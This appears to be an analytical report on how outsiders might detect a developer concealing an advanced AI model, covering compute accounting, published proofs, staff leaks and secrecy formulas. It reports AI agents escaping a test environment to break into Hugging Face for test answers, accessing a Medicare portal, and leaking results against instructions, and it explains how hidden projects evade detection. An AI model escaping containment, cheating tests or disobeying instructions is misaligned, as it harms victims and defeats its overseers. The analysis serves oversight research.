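All these methods can show only whether a site exists, how large it is or what equipment it has. A developer can hide a model without a secret site by running it in a known data centre, on chips it openly rents, alongside the machines that serve customers. The roofs and fans would look the same from above whichever model was running. Epoch AI lists two known sites that could each hold the reference developer's entire stock of chips, Colossus 2 (about 1.48 million H100-equivalents) and Stargate Abilene (1.02 million).

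Some of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cover how chips are used. Inspectors would have continuing access to known sites and would install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic from outside the chips, and rerun some of the work the developer claimed to have done to check the results. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough, if only because dissatisfied inspectors could cut the power. Without such access, outsiders have to infer what the chips are doing from calculations.

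### The compute account

Every machine that a developer controls has to be doing something, even if that is nothing:

total computing power = customer service + training + research + internal agents + idle machines

Serving customers means running models for them, which the industry calls inference. Training produces new models, and research includes the smaller experiments that lead up to a training run. Internal agents are AI systems that do the company's own work, such as writing its software. Idle machines are broken, waiting for work or held in reserve. If outsiders could estimate how much computing power a developer's known products, training and research use, the rest would be its unexplained compute.

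In the reference scenario, the company has 1 million units of computing power. Suppose outsiders estimate that customer service takes between 400,000 and 700,000 units, which leaves 300,000 to 600,000 for everything else. A hidden project that uses 100,000 units would take a tenth of the company's computing power, but that is only a third of the 300,000-unit uncertainty about customer service.

The leftover compute also has to cover legitimate uses. Suppose ordinary training, research, internal agents and idle machines account for 250,000 to 500,000 units (these figures are invented). Subtracting both ranges from a million leaves between minus 200,000 and 350,000 units unexplained. The developer with the hidden model falls well within that range, and so does an otherwise identical developer that used the same 100,000 chips to retry a failed training run.

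That calculation generously assumed that outsiders knew the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of it for five developers at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 934,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1,541,000 |
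| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 875,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1,032,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 149,000 |

Each of these intervals is wider than 100,000 units, in most cases many times wider, so a project of that size would fall within the uncertainty. SpaceXAI's is by far the narrowest, probably because xAI owned most of its chips and kept them in a few enormous sites that outsiders could examine. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI laboratory and other businesses. If outsiders could estimate the reference developer's total about as well as Anthropic's, they would put it between 710,000 and 1.44 million units.

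OpenAI's interval is over 900,000 units wide, even though OpenAI is the only one of the five developers to have disclosed its capacity over time in terms of electrical power. That capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A company that wanted to hide something could stop publishing that figure. For the other four developers, Epoch AI relies on reported spending, financial filings and analysts' estimates, and its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) states that setting the ranges involves some guesswork.

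The computing power used to serve customers is harder to estimate than the total. Outsiders can make a fair guess at how many users a product has and what they pay, but they also need to know how much computing an average answer takes. That depends on the size of the model and on engineering methods that developers keep secret. From reported figures, Epoch AI could say only that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. On the median estimate for the end of that year, an even split would mean about 870,000 units for each. If the true split were 45 to 55, about 87,000 units would shift from one use to the other, nearly as many as a hidden project would need.

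Training and research are harder still to account for. Epoch found in earlier work that most of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Subtracting the training runs of all the models a developer has released would therefore leave most of its research computing unexplained, even if it were hiding nothing. This problem is probably getting worse. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, running models and continuing research seem to be taking a growing share of spending that used to go mainly to training.

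Outsiders know least about internal agents, which would also be the main use of a hidden model once it was trained. For idle machines they have at least a general figure, since AI data centres typically draw between 60% and 80% of their full power on average, according to Epoch AI. For the reference developer, that 20-point range amounts to 200 to 260 megawatts, while a hidden project of 100,000 units would draw 100 to 130 megawatts. Even a utility that measured the total load to the kilowatt couldn't distinguish the project from an ordinary busy month.

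To notice 100,000 units out of a million, outsiders would have to know the total, the amount used to serve customers and the amount used for normal research, each to within a few per cent. Someone with access to a cloud company's books might be able to find the total. Finding the other two would require the developer's own records.

### When a project crowds out other work

A larger hidden project would be harder to absorb. If it needed 500,000 units, the reference developer would have to take chips from other uses, and customers might notice tighter usage limits, slower replies, waiting lists or discontinued products.

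OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, and R&D World linked the closure to a need for processors. This is about as clear a sign of displacement as outsiders can get, because a whole product disappeared and they could infer that OpenAI valued the chips more elsewhere. But they couldn't tell whether the chips went to serving paying customers of other products, training a model that OpenAI later sold, or training one it never intended to sell. OpenAI released several models in the following months, so it had ordinary uses for the chips.

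Rationing is a weak signal because successful AI companies do it routinely. Their demand grows faster than their data centres, so they limit customers' use while they wait for chips. Rationing would be a stronger signal at a developer that had added capacity but had flat sales and no new products, because that developer should have chips to spare.

How a developer uses its spare chips may be better evidence. SpaceX now rents part of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A developer with a model that could do its researchers' work would be reluctant to do this, because the chips would be worth more to it than the rent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with a hidden model has a 5% chance of renting out a large share of its chips, and an ordinary developer that has fallen behind has a 30% chance. If an observer initially thought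 there was a 5% chance that a developer had a hidden model, seeing such a rental would lower that estimate to about 0.9%, while seeing none would raise it only to about 6.7%. Rentals are therefore more useful for clearing a developer than for accusing one. They are also poor evidence if the hidden project is small, since a company that needs 100,000 chips for it can still rent out many others.

A fast-growing developer can easily supply a hidden project without taking computing capacity from its customers. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, an average gain of some 113,000 a month. At that pace, a single month's deliveries could supply a project of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

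Internal use can also grow very fast for ordinary reasons. OpenAI has reportedly increased the computing power it uses for coding inside the company about a hundredfold. That multiple is hard to interpret without the starting level. A hundredfold rise from 100 units would reach 10,000, well under 1% of OpenAI's total, while the same rise from 5,000 would reach half a million and make coding one of the company's largest uses of chips. A hidden model could cause such a rise, but so could staff using models already sold to customers to work on the company's own software. As more developers do this, heavy internal use becomes normal and therefore weaker evidence of anything secret.

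### Capacity and capability

Counting chips still helps narrow down which companies might have a model far ahead of the rest. Very few companies have several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, and as long as frontier models need large clusters, one of those companies is much more likely to have such a model than a firm with a thousand.

Within that group, capacity settles very little, because even the part that outsiders can't see is enough for serious work. Epoch AI reckons that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time. A project with a tenth of that could run several, though GPT-4 is a 2023 model and a low bar. A calculation gives a better idea. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the 8-bit precision that developers commonly use for training. If 100,000 of them achieved 35% of that speed,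 which is an assumption, they would perform about 7 × 10^19 operations a second:

- 10^25 operations would take about 40 hours
- 10^27 operations would take about five and a half months

Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed number of operations: 10^24 in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. A project small enough to go unnoticed in the compute account could exceed the two lower limits within two days and all four within half a year.

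Better algorithms keep lowering the computing a given ability requires. If computing needs fell fourfold a year, the rate Amodei guessed for costs, a model that takes 100,000 units today would take 25,000 next year and about 6,000 the year after. That last figure is below the size Clymer's program could find even when nobody was hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten add that training methods that need less communication between machines let a developer spread the work across several smaller sites. They expect detection of hidden sites to be the first part of a treaty to fail.

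Better training methods also let a developer in a well-known building improve its models without adding chips, and permits and satellite pictures don't show these methods. The connection between computing power and capability is already loose, since OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing power in its final training run than the disappointing GPT-4.5. If a hidden model started to find better algorithms by itself, its owner could move far ahead of a company with the same number of chips and the same electricity bill.

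## What a hidden model does outside the company

Electricity use and chip counts are poor evidence of a model's ability. The model's work is better evidence, if outsiders see any of it. In 2026 unreleased models proved famous theorems, and their developers or staff chose to publish the proofs. Unreleased models also got into other organisations' computers without their developer intending it. A developer set on secrecy can stop publishing proofs at once, but it may fail to prevent accidents like these.

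### Navier–Stokes, 722 manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with the speed of a smoothly moving fluid becoming infinite. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, which the company had begun to release five days earlier. OpenAI disclosed the new model only 11 days after starting to train it on 28 August, and said it was publishing to inform the world about the pace of AI progress.

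The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper. In one estimate the paper relies on four extra derivatives of a function where the Lean code needs five, so the code proves something slightly weaker at that step. The Lean check therefore doesn't verify the written proof, though the mismatch doesn't show that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay Institute described the problem on 11 September as having "apparently been settled"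 and promised an unhurried review.

OpenAI followed on 6 October with 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from an unnamed, unreleased model that the company had given roughly 4,000 problems. Checking has gone less smoothly here. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours. The company also revised another 14. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

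By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the collection to prove correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, has had the most thorough check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean and credited the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the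 hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the proof itself. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the broader version that Alpöge also claims. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award him the prize, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

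### What a proof is evidence of

A checked proof of a famous open problem is probably about the best index, in Jervis's sense, that outsiders will get. A developer can't fake a correct proof, and it is very unlikely to have bought one from a mathematician, since no mathematician is known to have had one.

When a company says its hidden model has proved something, the claim is a signal of capability, but outsiders have to rely on the company's reputation until they can examine the proof. In September OpenAI said that its internal model had solved more than 100 open problems but didn't say which, so outsiders couldn't check the claim until the manuscripts appeared. On 26 October the company said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has kept the 1,147-page proof unpublished while a committee of five physicists decides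 what to do with it, Hindustan Times reports.

Even a perfect proof doesn't show how much of the work the model did. The Lean check establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not who or what found the argument. The communities congratulated Alpöge in their statement without mentioning Claude. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

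OpenAI's staff also gave its model a lot of help on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them the solution to an easier problem and passed useful ideas between groups. About 10,000 agents worked at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, and that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

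Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related equations, questioned whether OpenAI had also drawn on drafts the pair kept in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies this. If it did use them, the proof would make the model look more capable than it was without the drafts.

The 722 manuscripts may therefore be more useful for measuring a gap between internal and public models, although they are less reliable individually. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Outsiders could give a public model the same problems and a similar budget, cut it off from the internet so that it couldn't look up the answers, and see how many it solved. A low score would suggest that the internal model is better. But the comparison would overstate the internal model's advantage, because OpenAI has published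 its successes and not the thousands of problems that it says the model failed to solve. Sutherland has asked the company to publish those too.

### If the developer published nothing

All of this evidence exists because somebody chose to publish it. If OpenAI had kept its Navier–Stokes proof on its own servers, nothing outside the company would have been different. The company would have lost some prestige but no capability, so published proofs would not survive as a signal if developers were hiding their models. A developer hiding a model would probably prefer to use it on AI research anyway, and would have good reason to keep those results secret.

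Authors can also choose when a result appears. Alpöge made his discovery late on 15 November and messaged Anthropic's chief executive to ask whether he could announce it, since the company was about to list its shares, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He published the day after the listing, so for five days the public had no sign that the Riemann Hypothesis had been solved.

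A developer might instead publish a result without naming the model. The Riemann announcement came fairly close to this, because Alpöge named Claude but not the version, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg (Eisenstadt and Metz, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). Later press reports, such as one by Axios that Business Today relayed, revealed that he had used an unreleased research version.

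Even if he had not mentioned Claude, outsiders would have suspected a machine, since nobody writes 17 million lines of Lean by hand. The choice of problems can also be a clue. Some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated those questions itself.

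But these clues point to AI in general. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a variety of models, including OpenAI's, for the results they announced in September, and anyone can now pay for a model that writes long proofs in awkward prose. A reader of an uncredited proof would have to decide whether it came from a hidden model or from a talented mathematician using a commercial one. A single result would rarely settle that, but a stream of major results from one company's staff, in fields they had never worked in, would be much harder to explain without a hidden model.

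Developers' published work lets outsiders follow the progress of internal models for as long as publication continues. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related result. Anthropic did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof came about three months later. If Anthropic had stopped publishing in August, an outsider relying on its last statement would have badly underestimated its model by November.

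### The Hugging Face break-in

Accidents are different because the developer doesn't choose the time, the place or the audience. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they left the company's isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. The two companies and the public learned about it at different times:

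- **11–13 July.** The agents carried out the intrusion, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face detected it early the following week.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face told the public. It knew that an autonomous AI agent system had run the attack from start to finish, but not which model was behind it or who was running the system.
- **20 July.** OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it, according to the technical report it published in August. On the same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was covering the attack from the victim's account.
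- **21 July.** OpenAI publicly named its own models as the attackers. They were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails and "an even more capable pre-release model", as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports.

So for five days everyone could read about the attack and nobody outside OpenAI could publicly identify the attacker.

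Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how much a competent victim can work out alone. From more than 17,000 events in its logs, the company reconstructed the order of the attack, separated real damage from decoy activity, and recognised that the system seemed to be built on a security research tool. It needed AI to do this in hours instead of days. The commercial frontier models it tried first refused to analyse the attack data, so it used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. A smaller victim might not have managed the analysis, or even noticed the intrusion.

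The logs were much less informative about how capable the attacker was. They showed the minimum the agents could do, but not what else they could have done against a harder target. They also made it hard to separate the agents' skill from their number. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and hundreds of copies of a fairly good model running continuously can leave much the same record as a few copies of an excellent one. Because GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the unreleased model, even a perfect reading of the logs might not have revealed that an unreleased model was involved.

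### Naming the developer

Hugging Face considered two explanations for the model behind the attack. Someone might have tricked a commercial model into misbehaving, or used a downloadable model with no restrictions. Both guesses were sensible but wrong. A leading developer had lost control of its own test, a possibility Hugging Face didn't mention.

The agents were after the answers to an AI test, which in hindsight was a clue, because few criminals want such answers and an AI system taking the test has an obvious use for them. The clue might have narrowed the suspects to companies that used the test, but not to a single company. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement, and investigators can demand records from the internet and cloud companies whose systems an attacker passes through. They might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI, though probably not within five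 days.

OpenAI's admission was therefore decisive, and it seems to have been voluntary. One policy expert quoted by Transformer thought the incident wouldn't have been reportable under any of the three American state laws on frontier AI. In September, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios for *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. A developer hiding a model would have had a strong reason to say nothing, and the break-in might then have remained an unsolved crime by an unknown AI user.

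Two other incidents at OpenAI took far longer to come out. In one, the company's AI gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. A website's operators can use its logs to see that an outsider got in, when, and from which network address. But a brief visit like this may look the same as an ordinary intrusion, so the operators would learn almost nothing about the visitor's ability or who had built it.

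In the third incident, an unreleased OpenAI model posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July, at least ten weeks later. Test scores are what outsiders would most like to know about a hidden model, but GitHub's records would show only that an account had uploaded a file, and anyone can upload made-up scores. These scores became believable evidence when OpenAI confirmed where they had come from.

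The same model had made headlines in May for its mathematics, apparently for disproving a conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes that disproof to an unreleased model. The developer controlled when the public heard about both the disproof and the misconduct. The disproof became public in May and the misconduct in July, although the misconduct had happened by about 11 May.

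Of the victims in these three cases, only Hugging Face is known to have told the public first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that Anthropic and Meta have described similar escapes during internal testing, and that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its own tests. These other cases are public because a developer or a tester reported them. Nobody knows how many accidents have gone unreported, so the known cases can't show how often a secretive developer would be caught.

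### Kodak and the Trinity test

The 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk eventually exposed a secret Soviet programme, but a case from 1945 is more useful for thinking about attribution. That autumn, Kodak found dark spots on unused X-ray film. Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced them to radioactive cardboard in the packaging, and the cardboard to a mill in Vincennes, Indiana, that used river water. The radioactivity halved about once a month, which ruled out radium, the usual contaminant, and matched cerium-141, a product of splitting uranium or plutonium atoms. The source was Trinity, the first nuclear test, which the US Army had carried out in New Mexico on 16 July. Fallout had travelled more than 1,500 kilometres and got into the mill's water.

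The army had told local newspapers that the explosion was an accident at an ammunition store. Kodak wasn't investigating that story and had no access to the test site, but it happened to make a product that detects radiation. Its evidence was also specific, because in 1945 hardly anything except nuclear fission could have put cerium-141 into an Indiana river, and only one country had set off a nuclear bomb.

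Hugging Face's logs held nothing as distinctive as an isotope that only one programme could produce, and thousands of people could have been running AI agents that July. The closest equivalent would be a feat beyond every public model, such as breaking into a system that the best of them had repeatedly failed to enter. To show that the feat was beyond them, investigators would have to run the public models, with their guardrails off, against a copy of the same system. An organisation like the AI Security Institute is much better placed to try this than a typical victim.

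In the Kodak case, the trace survived an official cover story but was identified too late to reveal the secret. The United States revealed the bomb by using it on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, before Kodak had worked out what was wrong with its film. Webb published his findings in 1949.

### Strong evidence, rarely seen

An accident traced to an unreleased model identifies a hidden one only if it shows an ability that no public model has. Every developer tests models before release, including the company in the reference scenario whose training run disappointed, and that company's agents can escape too. An accident that did show such an ability would be strong evidence of concealment, since an ordinary developer could hardly cause one even by mistake.

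Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with a hidden model has a 12% chance each year of an accident that outsiders notice, trace to the company and recognise as something no public model could have caused. Investigators would wrongly reach the same conclusion about an ordinary developer in 0.5% of years. The likelihood ratio is then 24, so one such accident would raise the estimated probability that a developer has a hidden model from 5% to about 56%. A year without one would lower it only from 5% to about 4.4%, because even a developer with a hidden model would usually get through the year without being caught.

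Better containment would make the evidence rarer and weaker. Developers tightened their security after the incidents of 2026, and a developer with a secret to protect has an extra reason to do so. If its precautions cut the 12% to 3%, and investigators kept making mistakes at the same rate, the ratio would fall to 6 and an accident would raise the suspicion only to about 24%. A quiet year would barely lower it, to 4.9%.

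## Staff conduct, departures and leaks

An accident exposes a hidden model only by luck, but some of the developer's staff always know about it. They write code with the model, see its test results, or notice that a colleague's work has suddenly become much better. In the reference scenario, up to 3,000 people could know. They might reveal the model unintentionally through their behaviour or decide to tell somebody.

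### Late nights and online hints

The best-known attempt to infer a secret from office activity is the Pentagon pizza theory, which holds that a rush of orders at pizzerias near the US defence department means officials are working late on a crisis. Mouriquand explained in *What is the Pentagon Pizza theory eating away at the internet?* (2025) that the theory dates to the Cold War. The equivalent at an AI company would be lit windows, a full car park at midnight or a burst of excited posts from researchers.

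One informal test of the theory used 648 posts from an X account that reports how busy those pizzerias are. The analyst looked at the weeks around the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. After adjusting for how busy a nearby bar was, they found nothing unusual before either operation. The test is weak because it covers only two events, and the account posts selectively and once went quiet for months. Nobody seems to have published even a weak test like this for an AI company.

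A proper test would need a long record of ordinary late nights, which are common at AI companies because people work late before a launch, after a security breach or when a training run is going badly. In the reference scenario, the company whose model disappointed would also have a full car park. A company can also easily hide the signs of late work by feeding staff in its own canteen and telling them not to post about work.

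Posts by staff are at least about AI, but readers read far more into them than the writers meant. In August 2026 an OpenAI employee's post about Codex, the company's coding tool, led people to guess when the Astra model would come out. Axios reported that some resorted to numerology. Other hints are deliberate. Before OpenAI released the model it called Spud, its president, Greg Brockman, told Big Technology about "big model smell", the feeling of talking to a model much smarter than the last one. Remarks like these build interest in a coming product, and a developer hiding a model has no reason to allow them.

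### Hiring and reassignment

A company whose model does the work of researchers might hire fewer of them and move people into jobs the model can't do, such as building data centres. It might equally hire more, to make use of what the model finds. Outsiders can follow some of this through job adverts and the job histories people post online, but they would have to know which pattern to look for.

In June 2026 several well-known academics joined AI companies. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, listed the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas among the recruits to the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind, along with two philosophy professors. Hashim attributes the moves to pay and to the chance to see the newest systems from the inside, which are simpler explanations than experts on automation having seen something startling. Median salaries for American professors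 in these subjects run from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Recruits would want to see the newest systems whether those were a few weeks or a year ahead of the public ones. Most of them presumably accept the job before they see anything secret.

Reassignments are also ambiguous, because failure causes them as readily as success. Google overhauled its DeepMind laboratory when Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. The most suspicious pattern would be a company that stopped hiring researchers despite rising sales and plenty of chips, but public models can produce the same pattern by reducing the need for programmers. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* relayed a report in March 2026 that Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the code used to develop Anthropic's future models.

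### Departures

Resigning is a more serious act than posting, since the employee gives up a salary and often shares. Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he announced on 7 September 2026 that he was leaving. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed some of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

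Coxon warned about where the technology is heading and how companies behave, but didn't describe a particular unreleased model. A researcher could hold the same views after using only the models on sale. Nolan also points out that public resignations of this kind are "not uncommon" in the industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one happens in 90% of years at a developer with a hidden model and in 80% of years at a developer without one. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, and a resignation raises the estimated probability of a hidden model from 5% to 5.6%.

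People leave for many other reasons. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over surveillance of Americans and weapons that can kill without human authorisation, according to Fortune (2026). Even a cluster of departures from one team can have an ordinary cause. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that three safety researchers, apparently at OpenAI, left after an investigation into the sharing of technical details with an outside safety organisation.

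Employees who leave can face legal limits on what they say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after the press exposed it. A hidden model could also give employees a reason to stay, because their shares would be worth more and they would be closer to the most important work in their field. A low number of resignations is therefore weak evidence that a developer is not concealing a model.

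Signing a public letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and far more people do it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the pace of AI development. According to Infobae, the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, and were not asking for a halt at that point. They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so signing was hardly rebellious. The letter is good evidence that many insiders take the automation of AI research seriously. But the signatories came from several companies, and their names don't show which company, if any, had a model far ahead of the rest.

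### How much insiders know

All these signs are only as good as the knowledge of the people who give them. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck estimated the value of that knowledge for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He guessed that access to a frontier company's private information would be worth as much to him as being able to see 2.5 months into the future, and the staff he asked gave similar answers. Buck hears a lot of industry gossip, so the figure would be larger for most outsiders.

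He expects an ordinary technical employee to close more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive. The rest is information that the company restricts internally. Staff can also know that a model exists without understanding its significance. For example, ChatGPT's success surprised the people who had worked on it.

If the estimate is about right, AI companies had nothing years ahead of public models when Buck wrote, while Mythos was still unreleased. But he names two longer gaps. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, which was much better than earlier models at some kinds of work, secret for ten months. The o1 case also shows that a leak can reveal very little. Newspapers reported on the project in November 2023 under the name Q*, and outsiders argued for months about whether it mattered.

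Buck thinks competition now forces companies to release quickly. He expects that to change if one company pulls ahead because its AI is speeding up its own research. That company would be under less pressure to release anything, and the gossip might stop. His 2.5-month figure therefore applies to an industry without a hidden model and could be badly wrong if there is one.

### How long a secret lasts

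The physicist David Grimes proposed a formula for the chance that a secret comes out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that enormous plots, such as a faked moon landing, would collapse quickly. The formula for a constant number of people is:

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the probability that the secret has leaked after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that each person will leak it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. φ is the resulting leak rate for the whole group.

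Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, which lasted about six years and involved up to 30,000 people. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after a cure existed. The third was faulty forensic work at the FBI, which involved about 500 staff over six years. The lowest estimate of p, from PRISM, was 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year per million people. The highest, from the FBI, was 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about sixty times as high.

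For the reference developer, either the whole staff of 3,000 might know about the model or only a core group of 50. The formula gives these results:

| People who know | Leak rate per person (p) | Chance of a leak in 1 year | Chance in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 3,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 41% | 93% |
| 50 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2% | 5.9% |

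The uncertainty about p is as large as the difference between telling everybody and telling 50 people. The higher value is probably more accurate for a company where everyone counted knows the secret. For PRISM, Grimes deliberately counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, though far fewer people must have known about it, and this pushed his lowest estimate down.

If 3,000 people know and the higher rate is right, a year without a leak would lower a 5% suspicion to about 3%. With 50 people, it would hardly change the suspicion.

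The paper was criticized at once. PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) include a complaint that the model's values are "completely unsupportable", and the economist Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had used models with changing probabilities since 1972. Robbins (2017) also called the research flawed in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. Grimes (2016) admitted in *Correction* that his original equation was wrong whenever the number of people changes over time. The version for a constant group, which the table uses, still stands.

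The choice of cases is a bigger problem. As The Correspondent observed, any list of conspiracies contains only those that came out, so the estimate leaves out the secrets that people kept. Grimes accepted that this might make p too high, but thought his other assumptions more than offset it.

The formula also caps the predicted chance of a leak, because Grimes uses φ as a yearly rate even though it is a probability and can't exceed 1. Even if a million people knew a secret and each was likely to talk, the formula would give it a 37% chance of lasting a year. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same expression when applying the corrected model to newer theories.

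Secrets at AI companies can come out much faster than that. Fortune reported on Claude Mythos Preview four to six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. If 3,000 people had known and such secrets typically lasted five weeks, a constant leak rate would imply p of about 0.0024 a year, ten times Grimes's highest estimate. Business secrets leak as well. Hashim notes that a memo from Sam Altman to OpenAI's staff about restrictions on GPT-5.6 leaked to The Information, an industry news site. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* discusses financial accounts that Anthropic drew up in June while preparing to list its shares and that leaked in late September.

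These examples probably overstate how fast a hidden model would leak. An employee who tells a friend about a product weeks before its announcement does little harm. Employees would guard a model more carefully if they thought the company's future depended on it, and the company would tell fewer of them about it.

### A workforce that doesn't talk

AI itself might make it possible to keep the secret among far fewer people. Building a frontier model currently takes hundreds or thousands of skilled people, any of whom could leak. If AI systems did most of the research and programming, a small group could direct the work. If the developer had to trust 50 people instead of 3,000, the chance of a leak within a year would fall from 41% to 1.2% at Grimes's higher rate. An AI system doesn't resign in protest or talk to journalists over lunch, and its owner can record everything it does. This matters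 because the number of potential leakers would fall just as the secret became more important.

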